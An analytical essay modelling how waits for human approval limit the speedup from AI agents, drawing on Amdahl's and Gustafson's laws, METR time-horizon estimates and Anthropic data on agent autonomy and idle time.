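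In open-source projects, how soon a maintainer responds seems to depend partly on the day of the week. *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023) covers 20 large projects. The day someone submitted a pull request was the most important predictor of how soon a maintainer first responded, and requests from early in the week were more likely to get a response the same day. However, the best model was only moderately better than guessing, and the data exclude pull requests from bots. AI use also follows the working week. Anthropic reports that personal conversations rise from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. These figures don't measure how fast people answer approval requests, but they are consistent with fewer people being available to answer them at weekends.

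An agent with enough work between approvals can keep working overnight. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes analyses that each take roughly ten hours from start to finish, including autonomous work before an approval gate, idle periods caused by usage limits, and human review after the gate. If most of the ten hours come before the gate, an analysis that starts at 17:00 reaches it in the early hours of the morning and waits only for the rest of the night.

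### Gustafson's law and larger tasks

So far we have held the task fixed and measured how soon it gets done. Gustafson objected to measuring parallel computers this way. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had sped up three physics simulations by factors of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of at most 250.

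Gustafson explained that people with a bigger machine choose a finer grid or more time steps until the run fills the time they have, so the problem grows while the running time stays constant. Loading the program and other serial steps take about as long as before. If q is the serial share of the time on a parallel machine with N processors, a single processor would need q + (1 − q)·N times as long for the enlarged problem. This formula for the "scaled speedup" is known as Gustafson's law. With q = 0.4% and N = 1,024, the speedup is about 1,020, and it keeps rising with N.

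Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws are consistent. Shi converted Gustafson's serial fractions to fractions of the one-processor time and got 0.0004% to 0.0008%. With those values, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of 1,020 and 1,016. Enlarging the problem had made the serial fractions this small.

For an agent, the equivalent is to fix the elapsed time at, say, an eight-hour day and ask how large a job fits into it. With two approvals per task, the agent waits for half an hour and runs for 7.5 hours. It completes 750 hours' worth of work at r = 100, a speedup of 94, and 1,500 hours' worth at r = 200, a speedup of 188. If it has to stop for approval after every two hours' worth of work, it completes about 59 hours' worth in the day at r = 100, about 62 at r = 200, and never more than 64 at any r.

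Gustafson's law assumes that the serial part stays about the same size while the problem grows. Approvals that come once or twice per task meet that condition, so larger tasks raise the maximum speedup. If approvals instead come after every set number of hours of work, the serial part grows with the task. Choosing larger tasks then changes the question from how soon a job will be done to how much will be done by evening, but the maximum is still eight hours of work per hour.

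Even with only two approvals per task, the ceiling may still apply, because it's hard to believe that anyone could approve 750 hours' worth of work in two three-minute decisions. If review takes 0.025 hours per hour of work, about 217 hours' worth can be completed in the day at r = 100, and at most 304 with an instantaneous agent. The 304-hour maximum is a speedup of 38, just under the ceiling of 40.

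Larger tasks also make S harder to interpret, because S compares the agent with a person doing the same job by hand, and without the agent people might not have done the job at all. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other half writing four pull requests. With AI, the engineer writes pull requests twice as fast. The same day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. If the engineer instead uses the full eight hours to write four documents and eight pull requests, that output would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, provided the engineer divides the time sensibly. METR calls a job that people take on only because AI has reduced the work involved a "Cadillac task".

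The gap seems to be large in practice. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. These are self-reports, and developers in METR's early-2025 study overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. In a survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would not otherwise have done. Any speedup calculated for those tasks relies on a hypothetical figure for how long a person would have taken alone.

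## Whether the check-in interval stays fixed as agents improve

If the wait at each approval (w) stays the same, the speedup ceiling m/w rises in proportion to the amount of work an agent does between approvals (m). An agent that can do ten times as much work between approvals has a ceiling ten times as high. A rule that requires approval for every payment keeps m fixed however good the agent is. But if people check on an agent because it makes mistakes, a more reliable agent should need fewer checks.

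Liang makes the most detailed case that human involvement will keep pace with the size of the work. This conclusion is narrower than it sounds, and one of Liang's own formulas implies that m can grow very quickly.

### Liang's model of human effort

Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fixed share of them, ν, is "novel", meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and split the task into pieces the agent can handle. Each of these costs a constant amount of effort per decision, so total human effort is

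H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E

where the three c's are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and splitting. Five assumptions keep the coefficients constant, and Liang explains what would happen if each one failed:

| Assumption | What it means | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A1, independent decisions | Each decision needs its own small amount of instruction | One high-level instruction could settle many decisions, and effort might grow slightly more slowly than E |
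| A2, binary novelty | A decision is either novel or routine | Partly predictable decisions blur the line, but effort still grows in proportion to E |
| A3, checking means inspecting | Checking effort grows with the output | Tests or formal proofs could make checking effort constant |
| A4, the person knows what they want | Intent exists before the work starts | Exploratory work needs even more human input; an agent with its own goals needs none, and the model doesn't cover it |
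| A5, no learning during a task | The agent's knowledge stays the same throughout | Specification effort could grow as slowly as the logarithm of E |

Liang concludes from these assumptions that human effort is either proportional to E or constant. It cannot grow with the square root of E, for example, because it rises in proportion to E unless all four coefficients are zero. This follows directly from the assumptions, since four constants add up to a constant and no coefficient can shrink under them as the task gets longer, though Liang calls the result non-trivial. Liang concedes that this prediction is the most likely to be wrong.

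Liang's simulations build in the same assumptions, so they can't settle the matter. The fitted exponents were between 0.999 and 1.004, and even the effort per decision can be calculated in advance. In the medium-novelty setting, 30% of decisions are novel, and each of those takes one unit of effort to specify. Checking takes 0.05 units per decision, and each error adds two. The agent gets 5% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones wrong, or 0.245 errors per decision on average. Effort per decision should be 0.3 + 0.05 + 2 × 0.245 = 0.84, and the simulation gave 0.841. The outside evidence Liang cites, such as METR's early-2025 trial, doesn't measure how human effort changes with task length either.

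Even if Liang is right about the exponent, the coefficient can fall a lot. When 30% of decisions are novel, a more capable agent needs 0.36 units of human effort per decision instead of 0.84. Most of the remaining effort goes into specifying the novel decisions. Liang holds this fixed, although a better agent would presumably find fewer decisions novel. In another simulation, effort per decision fell from 1.05 when the agent could infer none of the person's intent to 0.06 when it could infer 99%. Doubling the length of a task still doubles the human effort each of these agents needs, but the best agent needs about a seventeenth as much as the worst for the same task.

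Apart from an agent that learns during the task, the clearest exception is a fully specified goal that a machine can check. Liang's example is an instruction to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. If the person has no other preferences, human effort is constant. But people usually do have other preferences, which they discover only when the agent proposes an app that is legally doubtful or likely to collapse after six months. Liang thinks the number of such discoveries grows with the complexity of the work, which is plausible, but no data support it.

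H also counts only the person's effort, but most of the delay in the 40-hour example is latency, which takes no effort. Elapsed time depends more on the number of stops than on H.

### Tenfold for each added nine

Liang's rule for spacing checks is more useful here than the effort formula. A person who wants the agent to get from one check to the next without an error with probability R can let it take

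k = ⌊log R / log p⌋

steps, where p is the chance that a single step succeeds and the brackets mean rounding down. With R at 80%:

| Success rate per step, p | Steps between checks, k | Checks in a 10,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 22 | 454 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 44 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 4 |

Under the formula, each extra nine in p makes the interval ten times as long, which conflicts with Liang's claim that checkpoint frequency "decreases only logarithmically with capability". If capability means a lower error rate, checkpoint frequency falls in proportion to that rate. If it means engineering effort, the frequency falls even faster, because Liang also says that each nine takes roughly the same effort. Liang may have been thinking of the number of nines needed for a given interval, which does grow logarithmically with the interval's length.

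The same paper has a second argument for this conclusion. Liang models an agent as drifting from what the person wants by a random amount at each step, so the typical drift grows with the square root of the number of steps. The person has to intervene about every δ²/σ² steps, where δ is the drift they will tolerate and σ is the typical error per step. Halving σ therefore quadruples the interval.

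For any one agent, the number of checks is proportional to the length of the task, as Liang says. But the rate of checks can fall from one agent to the next, in which case m is constant only until the next model comes out. If people respond by giving each new agent a task ten times as long, the number of checks per task stays the same and the ceiling L/(n·w) rises tenfold.

R is the share of checks at which the person finds nothing wrong, not the reliability of the finished work. At R = 80%, the person finds a problem at about one check in five. The formula also assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never notices its own mistakes. An agent that notices and repairs them can go further than k steps.

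### What time horizons imply for the interval

Nobody publishes m for real agents, but METR measures something close to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon is in the same units as m. To estimate the horizon, METR runs each agent on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve of success against task length.

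To get from a horizon to a check-in interval, one needs to know how failures are spread over a task. Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed the simplest possibility in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025): a constant rate of failure per hour of work. A task consists of many steps that could each end the attempt, and longer tasks have more of them. If the agent fails at a rate λ, it gets through m hours of work with probability e^(−λm). The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, equal to (ln 2)/λ, and the interval for reliability R is

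m = h · ln(1/R) / ln 2

With an illustrative horizon of 20 hours and waits of 15 minutes, requiring 80% reliability between checks gives an interval m of 6.4 hours and a speedup ceiling of 26. Requiring 99% reliability reduces m to 17 minutes and the ceiling to 1.2. The same agent could therefore be far faster than a person or hardly faster at all, depending on how many errors the approver will tolerate.

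Horizons have risen so quickly that METR has had trouble measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's estimates using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

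At a fixed R, m is proportional to the horizon, so a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would raise the ceiling about tenfold in a year if people check less often as the models improve. Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the horizon's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

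Horizons at higher reliability are shorter than Ord's constant failure rate implies. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it was only a sixth to a quarter as long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a May 2026 METR report that put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50% and 1.5 hours for 80%, or an eighth as long. With 15-minute waits, a 1.5-hour horizon limits the speedup to 6 times, instead of the roughly 15 that a constant failure rate would give. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

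METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them against clear criteria. The November update includes some tasks that need more judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

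Figures from inside AI companies suggest much shorter intervals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours extrapolated from benchmark scores. Naam finds that the extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

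If someone had to approve the work every 12 minutes and took 15 minutes each time, the ceiling on speedup would be 0.8, so the agent could never beat a person working alone. That is probably too pessimistic, because an 80% horizon is short whenever more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible for the agent at any length. Checking more often wouldn't make those tasks possible, so a team would do better not to give them to the agent. Still, the gap between tidy and untidy work looks larger than a year's progress in the models.

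### Does the failure rate change during a task?

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which is standard in survival analysis and allows the failure rate to rise or fall over time. Its shape parameter, written κ here, is 1 when the rate is constant and less than 1 when it falls. It was below 1 for every model. Ord put κ at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

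If the rate falls during a task, approval checks are close together early on and further apart later. The table compares the two cases for an agent with a 20-hour horizon, assuming the rate depends on progress through the whole task and doesn't reset after each check.

| Reliability between checks | Constant rate: interval | Constant rate: checks in 40 hours of work | κ = 0.6: first check after | κ = 0.6: checks in 40 hours of work |
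|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 hours | 6 | 3.0 hours | 4 |
| 95% | 1.5 hours | 27 | 16 minutes | 20 |
| 99% | 17 minutes | 137 | 1 minute | 104 |

At 80% reliability and κ = 0.6, the first four checks come after about 3, 10, 19 and 30 hours of work. A 400-hour task needs 18 checks, compared with 62 at a constant rate. The number of checks grows as L^0.6, the kind of intermediate growth that Liang's model excludes. This slower growth in checks would let the speedup rise with task length even if approvals got no quicker.

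The 99% row depends heavily on the choice of curve. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, although METR's curve fits the data slightly better. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

A more basic problem is that METR's curve compares different tasks. If half of all tasks had a constant failure rate of 0.5 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 0.01, the combined curve would show a failure rate of about 0.23 per hour for tasks of up to an hour, but only 0.01 between 10 and 20 hours. Nearly all the hard tasks would have failed by then, so nearly all the remaining tasks would be easy. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however good the data.

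If the failure rate stays constant during a task, succeeding at the task twice in a row is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. The horizon for four successes in four runs should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites a calculation from METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. The results of repeated runs are therefore more alike than a constant rate would produce, which is consistent with a failure rate that rises during the task.

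Zhao's tests reject a constant or falling average rate for five frontier models in METR's first data release, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also suggests that runs may instead agree because human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Telling these explanations apart would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

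Nobody knows yet whether checks can safely become less frequent as a task goes on, and a constant rate is a reasonable middle assumption. But the average may be a poor guide to any particular task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. More checks would only slow down the tasks it always gets right. On the tasks it always gets wrong, the first check that exposes the problem is useful, and later ones mostly confirm it.

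Very short intervals look doubtful for a similar reason. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI varies with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks that take a human between two and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. If pieces of a long task behave like short tasks, checking every three minutes instead of every 30 creates ten times as many waits and makes each piece hardly any more reliable.

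### The interval that minimises waiting and rework

A reliability target doesn't account for the agent's speed, which matters to someone who mainly wants the job done soon. A fast agent can redo spoiled work quickly, so it makes sense to check it less often even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

Suppose the agent makes λ errors per hour of work, and each error spoils everything the agent does between making it and the next check. On average that is half an interval, or m/2 hours of work, which the agent then redoes at speed r. For each hour of work in the task, the elapsed time is

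T/L = 1/r + w/m + λm/(2r)

The second term is waiting, which falls as checks get further apart, and the third is rework, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

m* = √(2rw/λ)

In 1974, John Young published a formula of the same form for how often a long-running computer program should save its state in case of a crash. The average loss is half an interval of work in both cases, even though a crash is obvious at once and an agent's error can stay hidden until someone checks.

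Putting m* back into the elapsed time gives

S = r/(1 + √(2λwr))

For illustration, let w be 12 minutes (0.2 hours) and λ be one error per 100 hours of work. At r = 10, the best interval is 20 hours of work and the speedup S is 8.3. At r = 40, the best interval is 40 hours of work and S is 28.6. The faster agent does twice as much work between checks but reaches each check after one hour of running instead of two. If the interval m stayed fixed at 20 hours, S could not exceed 100 for any agent. With the best interval m*, S has no upper limit in the formula, and for very fast agents it grows with the square root of r.

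The formula is an approximation that assumes λm is small. It ignores the chance of new errors in the redone work and any extra wait to have that work checked. λm* is 0.2 at r = 10 and 0.4 at r = 40, so the errors are still modest. However, square-root growth dominates only from around r = 250, where λm* reaches 1 and intervals contain one error on average. Between r = 10 and r = 40, S grows 3.4-fold, which is much closer to the fourfold growth in r than to the twofold growth in its square root.

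In a stricter version, the person finds the first error at each check, and the agent goes back to that point and works through another full interval before the next check. The table shows S for each version at its own best interval, and for the stricter version with m fixed at 20 hours.

| Agent speed, r | m* (hours of work) | S, simple formula | S, redone work checked again | S, redone work checked again and m fixed at 20 hours |
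|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 40 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 25.9 |
| 250 | 100 | 125 | 106 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 333 | 222 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 632 | 1,365 | 413 | 90 |

The stricter version does have a ceiling, because the person has to find every error and each one requires at least one wait. Each check confirms at most 1/λ = 100 hours of good work on average, however long the interval. S therefore stays below 1/(λw), which is 500 here, or five times the limit with m fixed at 20 hours. This ceiling doubles whenever the error rate halves. The difference between the versions hardly matters for present-day agents. METR says they are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, which puts them nearest the top row.

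These results assume that w is constant. If the person also needs 0.025 hours to review each hour of work, S at r = 40 falls from 28.6 to 16.7 and can't exceed 40 however fast the agent is.

With the time-saving interval, the chance of reaching a check without an error also falls, from 82% at r = 10 to 67% at r = 40 and 37% at r = 250. That makes sense when the agent can fix every error in a few minutes of running.

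### Errors that nobody can undo

A faster agent can replace a bad report sooner, but it can't unsend an email to a customer, recover deleted data that had no backup or make a leaked password secret again. Errors like these do the same harm whether the agent runs at r = 10 or r = 1,000, so speed doesn't make up for checking less often when an error can't be undone.

Suppose that 1% of actions of a certain type are wrong and, optimistically, that a 12-minute check catches every error. If a mistake means redoing work that takes 40 hours at r = 1, the expected rework at that speed is 24 minutes, so the check saves time. At r = 10 the expected rework falls to 2.4 minutes, less than the check takes. But if the mistake can't be undone and loses people 1,000 hours, the expected loss is ten hours at every r, so a faster agent gives no reason to drop the check. A more reliable agent might, but the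 error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.02% before the expected loss was down to 12 minutes.

The check on an irreversible action also has to come before the action. With reversible errors, the person can let work pile up and review it whenever that is most efficient. With irreversible actions, the task determines where the checks fall and how many there are, regardless of the agent's speed, so m is fixed again and the ceiling m/w applies.

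If the example above also includes one irreversible action for every ten hours of work, each with its own 12-minute approval, S falls from 8.3 to 7.1 at r = 10 and from 28.6 to 18.2 at r = 40. S can't exceed 10/0.2 = 50, however fast the agent is. A reviewer who also checks the earlier work during these approvals could skip most of the other checks, but the limit would still be 50. Even rare approvals become the main limit once the agent is fast enough, because all the other delays shrink.

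Many actions are only partly reversible. In the checkout example, a team can restore the old version of the shop within minutes, but it can't recover the orders that customers abandoned while the page was broken. The longer the fault goes unnoticed, the more orders are lost. Teams can often make actions easier to reverse by keeping backups, delaying the emails an agent drafts, or releasing a change to 1% of customers first. If these measures made half of the example's irreversible actions reversible, the ceiling would rise from 50 to 100 with the same agent and the same 12-minute waits.

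## How often deployed agents stop and how long they wait

Failure rates suggest how often people should check on an agent. Finding out how often they actually do requires data from real use, ideally on the hours of work between approvals (m) and the length of each wait (w). Two studies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, provide only indirect evidence on these quantities.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) uses two kinds of records. Those from Claude Code cover whole sessions, but only of one product, which people use mostly for programming. Those from the public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, cover thousands of customers. But Anthropic could only study a sample of 998,481 separate API tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) and couldn't link them into sessions. Claude did most of the classifying.

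| What Anthropic measured | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn in Claude Code | About 45 seconds | Running time between stops, m/r |
| Turn length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | From under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months | Whether m grows |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | From 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 | Number of approvals, n |
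| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for those with 750 sessions | Whether approvals come at a fixed rate |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Whether oversight has to block the agent |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones | Whether n grows in proportion to the work |
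| Claude's own stops that seek approval | 11% | How much waiting is for approval |
| API tool calls that look irreversible | 0.8% | How few approvals would be enough |

### From seconds of running to hours of work

A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Turn length is measured in clock time, so the amount of work in a turn is its length multiplied by the agent's speed, r. At an illustrative r = 10, a 45-second turn contains 7.5 minutes of work and a 45-minute turn contains 7.5 hours. If every turn ended in a 15-minute wait for approval, the ceiling on speedup would be 0.5 with the short turns and 30 with the long ones.

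A ceiling of 0.5 would make Claude Code useless to most of its users, so presumably most turns don't end that way. Someone at the screen can answer within seconds, and many turns end because Claude has done what the person asked. But a single turn may contain several approvals. Anthropic's definition doesn't list permission prompts among the things that end a turn, so a long turn could include some prompts and perhaps the time spent waiting for answers.

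The growth of the longest turns is some evidence that m is not fixed. Their length rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were letting existing models do more as they came to trust them. But nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, and the longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Turn length is also an awkward measure of m, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

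Anthropic compares its longest turns, which had reached about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50% chance of success. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, since one is running time and the other is human time. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of running is about five hours of human work, so the longest turns already roughly matched METR's estimate. The median turn held only about five minutes of human work. Anthropic's conclusion that people give models less latitude than the models can handle seems right for ordinary turns, but these figures don't show it for the longest ones.

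Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell by about 40% in four months. If sessions contained the same amount of work, m grew 1.6-fold, and the ceiling on speedup rose by the same factor if waits did not change. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have given it more work per session, in which case m grew by more. However, an intervention can be a correction or a new idea as well as an approval.

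The interval also depends on who gives the instructions. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know the subject better. The maximum speedup can therefore differ between people using the same model.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Permission prompts never stop the agent in a session with full auto-approval. The share of such sessions doubles with experience, so a model with approvals at a fixed interval describes experienced users less well than beginners. Experienced users instead interrupt the agent more often, in about one turn in 11 compared with one in 20 for beginners, and someone has to watch the agent to know when to interrupt. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring, but adds that experienced users may simply be attempting harder tasks.

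These users may also have been different from the start. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase comes from people finding the auto-approval setting. Now that auto mode is the default, the 20% and 40% figures are probably too low.

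On the API, human involvement was less common in complex tasks than in simple ones, which counts against the assumption that approvals grow in proportion to the work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The percentages for both simple and complex tasks are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. They also count "some form of involvement", which is much broader than approval.

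By contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Questions also stop the agent, so a complex task can involve a lot of waiting even if it has few approvals. Anthropic sorted the tasks by complexity, not length, so Claude may still have asked fewer questions per hour of work on the complex tasks, for example if they took five times as long.

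Similarly, only 11% of Claude's own stops were to seek approval. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access. If all of Claude's own stops take equally long, eliminating requests for approval would cut the waiting from these stops by only about a ninth. This does not count the prompts that permission settings force.

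The 0.8% figure, or one tool call in 125, matters most for a team that wants to approve only what it can't undo. If an hour's worth of work takes 40 tool calls (an invented figure) and each approval takes 15 minutes, the speedup ceiling is 0.1 when the team approves every call and 12.5 when it approves only the irreversible ones. The second ceiling is 125 times the first however many calls the work takes.

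However, an average over all customers doesn't show how much agents differ. If a tenth of the calls came from agents that mainly email customers, and 8% of those calls were irreversible, the overall figure would still be 0.8% even if no other calls were irreversible. The email agents' ceiling would be only 1.25. Software engineering also accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

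### What it would mean to wait 80% of the time

In the other study, Wilmers and colleagues examined Anthropic's own workforce in October 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents in the study spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. The body of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives this figure as a share of all session time, though its summary gives it as a share of delays. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, specifies that the figure refers to interactive sessions, which an employee directs. It therefore excludes agents that run on their own, which presumably wait much less.

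Taken at face value, the figure means that an hour of session time contains 12 minutes of running and 48 minutes of waiting. An infinitely fast agent would remove the 12 minutes and make the session 60/48 = 1.25 times as fast. Removing every wait would make it 60/12 = 5 times as fast. Halving the waits would also help more than doubling the agent's speed, making the session 1.67 times as fast rather than 1.11.

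In the basic model, if waits take up 80% of the time, the speedup is 80% of its ceiling and the waiting cost ratio is 5. The ceiling also depends on r. At r = 10, the speedup over a person working alone would be 2 and the ceiling 2.5, while at r = 100 they would be 20 and 25.

The factor of 5 applies to approvals only if all the waiting is for approval. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the agents as waiting for instructions, confirmation of results or the next direction. The gain from removing approvals depends heavily on their share:

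| Share of the waiting that is for approval | Gain from removing all approvals |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.67 times |
| 25% | 1.25 times |
| 11% | 1.10 times |

The last row uses the share of Claude's own stops that sought approval in the February study. This is only a rough guide, because the study covered all Claude Code users several months earlier and counted stops rather than minutes. Even so, abolishing approvals would probably speed up a company's agents by less than a factor of five.

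### Why an idle agent may not be delaying anything

Requests can wait overnight because people go home. A session with four hours of running and one 16-hour night is 80% idle even if the person answers every other request at once. How much of the figure this explains depends on how long a wait can be and still count. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) describes a cut-off for another result from the study, that agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That calculation excludes waits longer than 30 minutes and assumes that employees work 40 hours a week.

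If the same cut-off applies to the 80%, it excludes nights and weekends, so they can't be the explanation. But it would also exclude some genuine waits for approval, such as a request left unanswered overnight, so the data would underestimate w wherever a few long waits account for most of the delay.

The cut-off also affects what counts as an "agent hour". Leaving out only the long waits suggests that shorter ones are included. In that case, and if the 80% waiting share also leaves out only long waits, the six agent hours per employee hour include 4.8 hours of waiting and 1.2 of running. If all six are running time, the agents wait for another 24 hours per employee hour. The average employee would then need 30 sessions open throughout a 40-hour week, or about seven if they stay open day and night. Both are possible at a company where, according to Dominguez, research organisations reach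 19 agent hours per employee hour.

A session can also stay open after its task is done. In the checkout example, the agent runs for six minutes and waits 28 minutes for approval, and the fix is live at 14:40. If the developer leaves the session open and types an unrelated request at 15:00, the agent has been idle for 48 of 54 minutes, or 89% of the time. Only 28 of those idle minutes delayed the fix. During the other 20, the agent had finished the task and was waiting for a new one.

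The person may also be busy with another agent. Each session then takes longer, but total output can still rise, and an agent's idle time is a problem mainly when someone needs its result. Code commits per engineer at Anthropic reached about five times their December 2025 level. More commits don't necessarily mean more useful work, but they suggest that engineers are getting much more out of their agents despite the waiting. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

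Some of the idle time does go into decisions. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words per minute. According to Hochstein, a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who only read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the week's output.

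So engineers can't be reading everything before they let their agents continue. Much of the output may not need a full reading, since a person can often judge a change from a test result or a short summary. The 424 hours are an estimate of how long full inspection would take, not of the decision time d that people spend. How much people miss when they read less is a separate question from how long they take.

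How long agents wait also depends on whether people can tell which request to open first. An engineer quoted by Hochstein says that agents make trivial requests sound as urgent as serious ones, so an approval that is holding up a release may wait behind a minor question. Employees have responded partly by writing down answers in advance, much as Mathews recommends. Dominguez reports that they had 8,500 of these standing instructions on file, up from a few hundred a year earlier. Each instruction might prevent a stop, but the count doesn't show how many stops were prevented.

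Figures from outside Anthropic cover other parts of the wait. The 109 minutes that GDPval's graders took per task include only decision time, not latency. The code-review study by He, Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI-authored changes took about 20% longer, measures from the first human review, so it leaves out the time a change waited before anyone looked at it. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR post, estimates how long people spent working with Claude Code from the messages they typed. When one session starts another, a message written by the model can look like one a person typed, but a spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes of this kind.

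Records of the person's activity and the agent's idle time would be more useful together. If software logs when the agent asks, when the person opens the request and when they answer, then a is the time from asking to opening and d is the time from opening to answering. The software would also have to log why the agent stopped, to separate approvals from questions and finished tasks.

### Running the same task at two speeds

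Another approach avoids having to classify idle time. Run the same task with a slower and a faster agent, and see how much of the elapsed time doesn't shrink. Write the elapsed time as

T = L/r + b

where b is all the time that doesn't depend on the agent's speed. In the basic model b is n·w. Suppose that a task takes nine hours at r = 10 and seven hours at r = 20. Doubling the speed halves the running time and saves two hours, so the running time was four hours at first. The other five hours are b.

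The calculation doesn't need L or the agent's absolute speed, only how much faster one run is than the other. If the faster agent is k times as fast, and the two runs take T₁ and T₂, then

b = (k·T₂ − T₁)/(k − 1)

which here is (2 × 7 − 9)/1 = 5 hours. The ceiling over a person working alone does need L. If the task is 40 hours of work, as in the earlier example, the ceiling is 40/5 = 8.

Ideally, the two runs would differ only in speed. A newer model would also make different mistakes and ask different questions, which would change b. Some developers sell the same model at two speeds. For example, Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. A team could also slow an agent down by adding delays.

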